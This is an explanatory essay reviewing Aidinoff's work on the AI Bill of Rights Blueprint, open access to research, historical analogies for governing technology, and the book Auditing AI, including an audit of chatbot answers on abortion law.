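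In the interview *Alondra Nelson*, the host introduced Nelson as the person who had led the Blueprint's development. Harvard's Department of the History of Science says that Aidinoff "helped lead a team of 150 policymakers" on initiatives including the Blueprint. When he left, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy listed the Blueprint's launch among the things the office had done under his leadership, along with restarting Biden's cancer program and beginning to carry out the CHIPS and Science Act. Offices tend to give departing staff generous credit, and neither description credits him with a particular passage or decision. He probably contributed most by keeping the project moving after Lander's resignation and helping to get it through the long round of consultation.

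The Blueprint couldn't give the benefits applicant a new right to sue or the state a new duty. It relied on agencies to use their existing powers. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, for example, promised guidance on software that landlords use to screen tenants, and the Department of Education promised recommendations on AI in schools. In some areas those powers were weak. Alex Engler, a Brookings researcher whom Hendrix also interviewed, pointed out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could act against an employer that used discriminatory hiring software, but not against the company that sold it.

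The most serious criticism came from Harlan Yu, who runs Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice. He said at the Brookings event that he was "extremely troubled" by a disclaimer on the second page, which seemed to exempt law enforcement and national security, where he thought people needed the protections most. Yu assumed politics had made the disclaimer necessary, and he still called the document a major step forward.

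Friedler replied to the panel's comments as a group. She said that OSTP wasn't claiming its principles were new, and that it wanted to put the White House's weight behind them and help people apply them. This is a fair response to those who were tired of statements about AI ethics, but it doesn't answer Yu. Venkatasubramanian had come closer to an answer two months earlier, when he told Hendrix that police use of AI had many known problems and very little governance. He said investigators often use these tools before a case reaches court, so nobody examines them as they would evidence at a trial. That seems like a good reason to include the police, and leaving out officials who can arrest people is a large gap in a document about rights.

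Biden later issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and Nelson's host called the Blueprint a cornerstone of it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The Blueprint had never been binding, so he didn't need to revoke it. As of 2026, it no longer guides federal policy, but it remains in the archive of Biden's White House website, where people outside the government can still use it as a checklist.

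### Free access to federally funded research

The other initiative on Aidinoff's Harvard page, public access to federally funded research, has lasted better. A 2013 policy let publishers keep articles on this research behind a paywall for up to a year. In August 2022, Nelson sent federal agencies a memo telling them to end the delay and update their policies by December 31, 2025, ExecutiveGov reported. From 2026, the public would generally be able to read the articles and see the supporting data for free as soon as the articles came out, according to Ambrose (2022), in *Science Committee Presses OSTP on Public Access Policy*.

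A nurse at a small clinic, for example, could read a new federally funded study without a journal subscription. If readers don't pay for publishing, journals can charge authors instead, but some of that cost may then come out of research grants. In October 2022, the Democratic chair of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson, and its senior Republican, Frank Lucas, wrote to Prabhakar asking for clarification. They were concerned that the memo had so little detail about how agencies would carry it out.

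Nelson issued the memo. Harvard says Aidinoff helped lead the team behind it, and describes his role in the Blueprint the same way. The policy remained in place after the change of president. The National Institutes of Health, the largest federal funder of medical research, put its version into effect on July 1, 2025, six months before the deadline. Agencies could easily do what OSTP asked because they already set conditions on their grants, and researchers who wanted the money had a strong reason to comply.

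## Writing on how AI should be governed

Federal agencies could make researchers share their articles because the agencies controlled the grants. Most AI companies don't depend on federal grants, so it is harder to say who should set limits for them and how. Aidinoff and David Kaiser, his former adviser, take up this question in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. A longer version, *We've Been Here Before*, appears in the National Academy of Sciences volume on AI in scientific research.

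Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that people make new technologies and can therefore govern them, but that experts can't do it alone. Scientists who see a danger in their own field often try to police themselves by setting limits on their work, such as a pause, without outside oversight. Commentators on AI tend to cite a single precedent, usually the Manhattan Project or a 1975 meeting of biologists at Asilomar, California. Aidinoff and Kaiser compare AI with both of these and with the lie detector.

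### Nuclear secrets

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found the first sign of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that makes atomic bombs possible. By the following spring the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, was asking colleagues to stop publishing about it. Some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. Szilard then suggested that they send papers to journals as usual, to record who had found what first, and that editors hold back the dangerous ones. Some journals went along, but nobody could force physicists to take part. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that *Physical Review* was printing fewer papers on fission, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder.

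The US government used its power to enforce secrecy. From 1942 the Manhattan Project ran background checks on its scientists and limited what each of them knew. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made categories of nuclear information "born secret," or classified by default. Scientists had successfully lobbied for a civilian agency to run the nuclear program, but the FBI and the House Un-American Activities Committee soon targeted several of them for supposed communist sympathies. Officials often refused to show the scientists' lawyers the relevant information, citing national security.

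Aidinoff and Kaiser use the history of nuclear secrecy to warn people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI. They accept that the government was right to keep some nuclear secrets, but argue that the system grew until it blocked legitimate research, private investment and political debate, while the Soviet Union still built its own bombs with the help of spies. They add that too much secrecy "arguably" sped up the arms race. That claim is harder to accept, because Soviet scientists might have worked even faster with more American papers to read. The history also gives limited help to anyone deciding whether to publish a powerful AI model, because Aidinoff and Kaiser don't offer a way to judge how much secrecy is justified.

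### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

Biologists in the 1970s went further than Szilard and asked one another to stop some experiments. Recombinant DNA techniques let them combine genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford and a small group of colleagues worried that a dangerous bacterium might become resistant to antibiotics, or that a harmless one might acquire genes that cause cancer. The work needed only benchtop equipment, so an accident could happen in the middle of a city.

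In July 1974 they published a letter asking for a voluntary pause, and many researchers supported it. The following February, scientists at Asilomar recommended extending the pause and proposed ways to match a laboratory's safety measures to the risk of its experiments. Federal officials drew heavily on this advice for the rules they issued in June 1976 for research funded by the National Institutes of Health.

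Aidinoff and Kaiser continue the story past the point where people who tell it as one of successful self-policing usually stop. They turn to Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. On the evening the federal rules came out, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing there by saying that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake." Scientists, doctors, officials and other residents then spent months working out local rules through a new review board. If they couldn't agree on rules the city council would accept, the city might ban the work completely.

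The board met in public twice a week through the autumn. Researchers explained their experiments to people with no scientific training, and on other evenings the board held debates over rival safety proposals. It eventually asked for a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal rules. The council passed the ordinance unanimously in February 1977, two years after Asilomar.

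Cambridge later became a major center of biotechnology, and Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the ordinance with building the necessary trust. Harvard and MIT presumably helped a good deal too, so the boom is better evidence that strict local rules didn't drive the industry away than that they attracted it. The biologists also deserve more credit than Aidinoff and Kaiser give them when they call self-policing a small part of the process, because the scientists' pause gave everyone else time to act and they largely wrote the federal rules.

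The chapter adds a parallel case from the same decade, the National Research Act, which Congress passed in 1974 after news of abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study on Black men in rural Alabama. The act requires a local board to review federally funded research on people, and at least one member has to represent nonscientific concerns. Research continued under the act, but Aidinoff and Kaiser think its protections fit AI badly, partly because the harm may come long after the data is collected. A person whose photograph helps train a facial recognition system has probably never agreed to it and may never find out.

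### Lie detectors, fingerprints and faces

Szilard and Berg wanted to hold a technology back, but John Larson, a physiology student and police officer in Berkeley, California, was eager to use his. In 1921 he tried his polygraph, which continuously recorded a suspect's blood pressure, on the case of a diamond missing from a boarding house where 90 women lived. One woman's blood pressure fell sharply, and she confessed after several more days of questioning. Newspapers renamed the machine the "lie detector," which annoyed Larson. Berkeley's police chief hoped it would make his force look scientific.

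Courts were more skeptical. In 1922 a judge rejected a polygraph test that supported James Frye, a murder defendant who said his confession had been forced. The case produced a rule that scientific evidence had to come from methods that scientists generally accepted. The rule helped keep polygraphs largely out of criminal trials, but it did not apply in workplaces. Aidinoff and Kaiser cite a 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. The report estimated that employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year, although evidence that the tests worked was limited.

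Aidinoff and Kaiser present this as what happens without democratic oversight. But neither version of their argument discusses the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, in which Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants and staff. The law came 67 years after Larson's boarding house case, and that delay supports their view that oversight should start early. The law also means that the polygraph came under more control than they suggest.

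Fingerprinting is their example of a better path. It is far from perfect, but experts have reviewed and standardized it for decades, and the people who testify about it have to train. In 2004 an Oregon lawyer was jailed in connection with the Madrid train bombings because of a mistaken match. Expert panels responded by reviewing the method's scientific basis and updating its procedures.

They think facial recognition is more like the polygraph. They say that thousands of American police departments can buy the software without any regulation, and that officers have wrongly arrested Black men after false matches. Sometimes the police had also failed to look for other evidence that their procedures required, so better software would solve only part of the problem.

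They also cite a National Institute of Standards and Technology test of nearly 200 algorithms. Almost all had large racial disparities in false positives, which occur when software mistakes two different people for the same person. Aidinoff and Kaiser put the rate for Black men from West Africa at more than 100 times the rate for white men from Eastern Europe. False positives were also more common for women than for men in every region. The agency published these results in 2019, so they describe software that is now at least seven years old and can't be assumed to match the error rates of current products.

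### From three cases to AI

Aidinoff and Kaiser draw three principles from this history. Self-policing is not enough, because scientists are bad at predicting what governments and the public will do with their inventions. Oversight must extend beyond researchers. And reviews must be repeated, because the technology and its uses keep changing. They want civic organizations with a long record of defending rights to have real power in those reviews.

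Aidinoff and Kaiser give good evidence against relying on self-policing, but they overstate it slightly. They begin by calling self-policing "never enough" and end by saying, more carefully, that voluntary pauses have "rarely, if ever" been sufficient. Three cases can't establish "never," especially when they don't look for a field in which self-policing worked. But their point probably applies even more strongly to AI. Szilard and Berg asked academics to give up some credit and time, while a company that pauses its AI work may lose customers and investors to a competitor that doesn't.

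The evidence for wider oversight is more mixed. In Cambridge, residents improved on the experts' rules. But in the polygraph case, scientists and judges doubted the machine while newspapers, police and employers loved it, so giving the public more say in 1921 might have made things worse. Cambridge residents had months of meetings in which they could question scientists and hear the other side. Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend this kind of extended debate, and judging by the polygraph case, the debate may matter more than the number of people involved.

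Cambridge's approach would be hard to copy for AI. The city could inspect the laboratories because they were inside its limits, and its threat of a ban was credible, but an AI company can serve people in Cambridge from a data center in another state. Michael Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the RAND Corporation, also covers nuclear technology and genetic engineering, and adds the internet and encryption. Vermeer emphasizes the difference between governing physical things and governing things like software. AI involves both. A large data center is easy to find, but once a company has published a model, anyone can copy it.

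Aidinoff and Kaiser admit that no past case is a perfect analogy, but say the differences can also help clarify the options. That's reasonable, but they spend much more time on the similarities. They could have examined speed, for example. An AI model can become outdated in less than the two years that passed between Asilomar and the Cambridge ordinance.

Aidinoff and Kaiser also share credit with five other scholars for *Strategies to Govern AI Effectively*, which appears to be a joint heading for separate essays rather than a shared argument. According to its one-sentence summary, AI speeds up scientific discovery but makes it harder to repeat results and hold people responsible for them. One of the five, Urs Gasser, doubts in *Governing AI With Intelligence* (2024) that a universal strategy will emerge, but sees a "thickening web of AI norms" in the many ethics principles, technical standards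 and laws around the world. His work supplements that of Aidinoff and Kaiser, who write more about who should take part in oversight than about which legal tools to use.

### *Auditing AI*

Recurring reviews need some way of checking what a system actually does, which is the subject of *Auditing AI*, a short book that MIT Press published in 2026 and made free to read online. Its eleven authors, who include Aidinoff and Alondra Nelson, call themselves the Marquand House Collective. Most of the others are computer scientists. Co-author J. Nathan Matias (2026) says in *Book: Auditing AI* that Christian Sandvig brought the group together at the Institute for Advanced Study. The University of Michigan's ESC Center commissioned the book, and its *Auditing AI Book Released* also lists the MacArthur Foundation and the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab as supporters. The eleven share credit for the whole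 text, so its claims are the group's rather than Aidinoff's alone.

The group defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the main claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026). In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, another co-author, traces the method to the civil rights era. Social scientists in the 1960s wanted to know whether employers and lenders were obeying new antidiscrimination laws. A researcher might send an employer two nearly identical applications, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant, and compare the replies. AI auditors test software in much the same way. Unlike financial auditors, they usually have no right to see the company's records, so they have to work from the outside.

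A recent audit by Metaxa's lab, separate from the book, shows the main steps. The researchers wanted to know whether chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude give accurate information about abortion law.

1. They built an answer key covering the law in every state, including time limits and exceptions.
2. They collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions that real people might ask.
3. They checked the answers against the key. On average about 78 percent were accurate, but accuracy ranged from 99 percent in Vermont to 44 percent in North Dakota and was generally much lower in states with more restrictions.
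4. They used data on pregnancies in each state to estimate how many people wrong answers could mislead, and arrived at more than 1.3 million at any given time.

Spring 2026 course slides from Penn HCI, the University of Pennsylvania's human-computer interaction group, ask students to make some of the many smaller choices an auditor faces, such as whether to test a system once or repeatedly, how to collect its outputs, and how to tell people about the findings. A single round of tests could miss a problem that appears after an update, which is a practical reason for Aidinoff and Kaiser's recurring reviews.

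*Auditing AI* devotes one of its six chapters to the steps of an audit and three to what happens after the test: interpreting the results, acting on them, and building the institutions that auditors need.

One of the group's main examples of an audit that changed policy involves SABRE, a computerized reservation system that American Airlines developed around 1960 and travel agents later used to book flights. Other airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and that passengers they had booked were ending up on American Airlines flights. They collected data on the pattern, and in 1983 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, investigated.

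American's president, Robert Crandall, told the board that giving the airline's own flights preference was the competitive reason for building the system, according to Cathy Davidson's enthusiastic review, *Auditing AI* (HASTAC, 2026). The board eventually banned this "display bias" in airline reservation systems.

The rival airlines' data mattered because a regulator had the power to act on it, and Crandall's frankness must have made the board's job easier. The rivals were also companies with a lot of money at stake, whereas a welfare applicant who suspects that software has mishandled her case can see only her own result and would find it much harder to show a pattern. The ban also covered only airlines. Metaxa points out that online shops still sort products by "top recommended" and similar labels, which let the seller choose what customers see first.

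### What audits miss

Another of the group's cases is the American system for allocating kidneys. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains that the old system sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to an older patient who didn't have long to live. From 2003, the nonprofit that runs the system led an effort to rewrite its rules, which included public debates. An early approach tried to maximize the years of life that patients would gain from transplants. According to Davidson's review, auditors measured how this would affect patients of different ages, genders, races and regions, and their findings forced a discussion about who should get the chance to live longer. The auditors could measure how much an older patient would lose under this approach, but whether that was fair depended on what people thought a fair system should do.

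Auditors who work from the outside also have trouble explaining their results. In the abortion audit, chatbots did worse in North Dakota than in Vermont, but the cause could be more complicated laws, less accurate material online, or something in how the companies trained their models. An engineer with access to the systems would have a better chance of finding out. Metaxa and their co-authors hope that governments will one day require companies to give auditors this access.

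Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, worry instead that an audit may approve a system built to do the wrong thing. They describe software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient would cost rather than how sick the patient was. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with similar illnesses, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. A measure closer to medical need would have raised their share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately might have passed it.

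This objection is close to Aidinoff's own argument that bad policy makes government technology fail. It is strong against narrow audits but weaker against the book. The group's definition covers expectations as well as technical claims, and Penn Engineering's introduction to the interview with Metaxa lists design flaws among the things an audit can find. Researchers found the problem with the health software by comparing its scores with how sick patients were, a test that fits the group's definition.

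In *Auditer l'IA*, a long French review, Guillaud (2026) writes that audits have become the main way to regulate AI almost everywhere. Guillaud worries that they could become the only way and grow less effective with use, with companies treating them as paperwork. New York City has required companies that use AI in hiring to publish audit reports since 2023. Metaxa supports such laws but says this one has many limitations. Diakopoulos makes the more general point that an audit only produces information, which somebody else has to understand and use. The group seems to agree, since much of the book is about what to do with the results.

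### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Automated systems already cause most of the harms described in these works. The publisher's summary of *Auditing AI*, which the ESC Center reproduces, mentions drones that mistakenly target civilians, false arrests after facial recognition errors, and hiring software that prefers men. Aidinoff and Kaiser also write about surveillance, the use of personal data without consent, and officials who use secrecy to silence critics.

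Neither version of the argument Aidinoff wrote with Kaiser discusses loss of control, the possibility that an AI system could act against people's wishes and nobody could stop it. Even the section on nuclear weapons is mainly about secrecy and politics. Davidson reads *Auditing AI* as an answer to executives who talk about AI ending the world, but her interpretation doesn't show that Aidinoff dismisses catastrophic risk.

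Someone who takes loss of control seriously would probably question Aidinoff and Kaiser's starting premise that people can govern AI because people made it. People can't always control what they make, as the biologists who feared a leak of dangerous bacteria understood. Recurring reviews are also most useful when people can still correct the mistakes they find. For a danger that nobody could reverse, the most relevant part of Aidinoff and Kaiser's history may be the biologists' decision to stop the riskiest experiments until they had safety rules. Aidinoff and Kaiser consider that kind of voluntary pause insufficient on its own.
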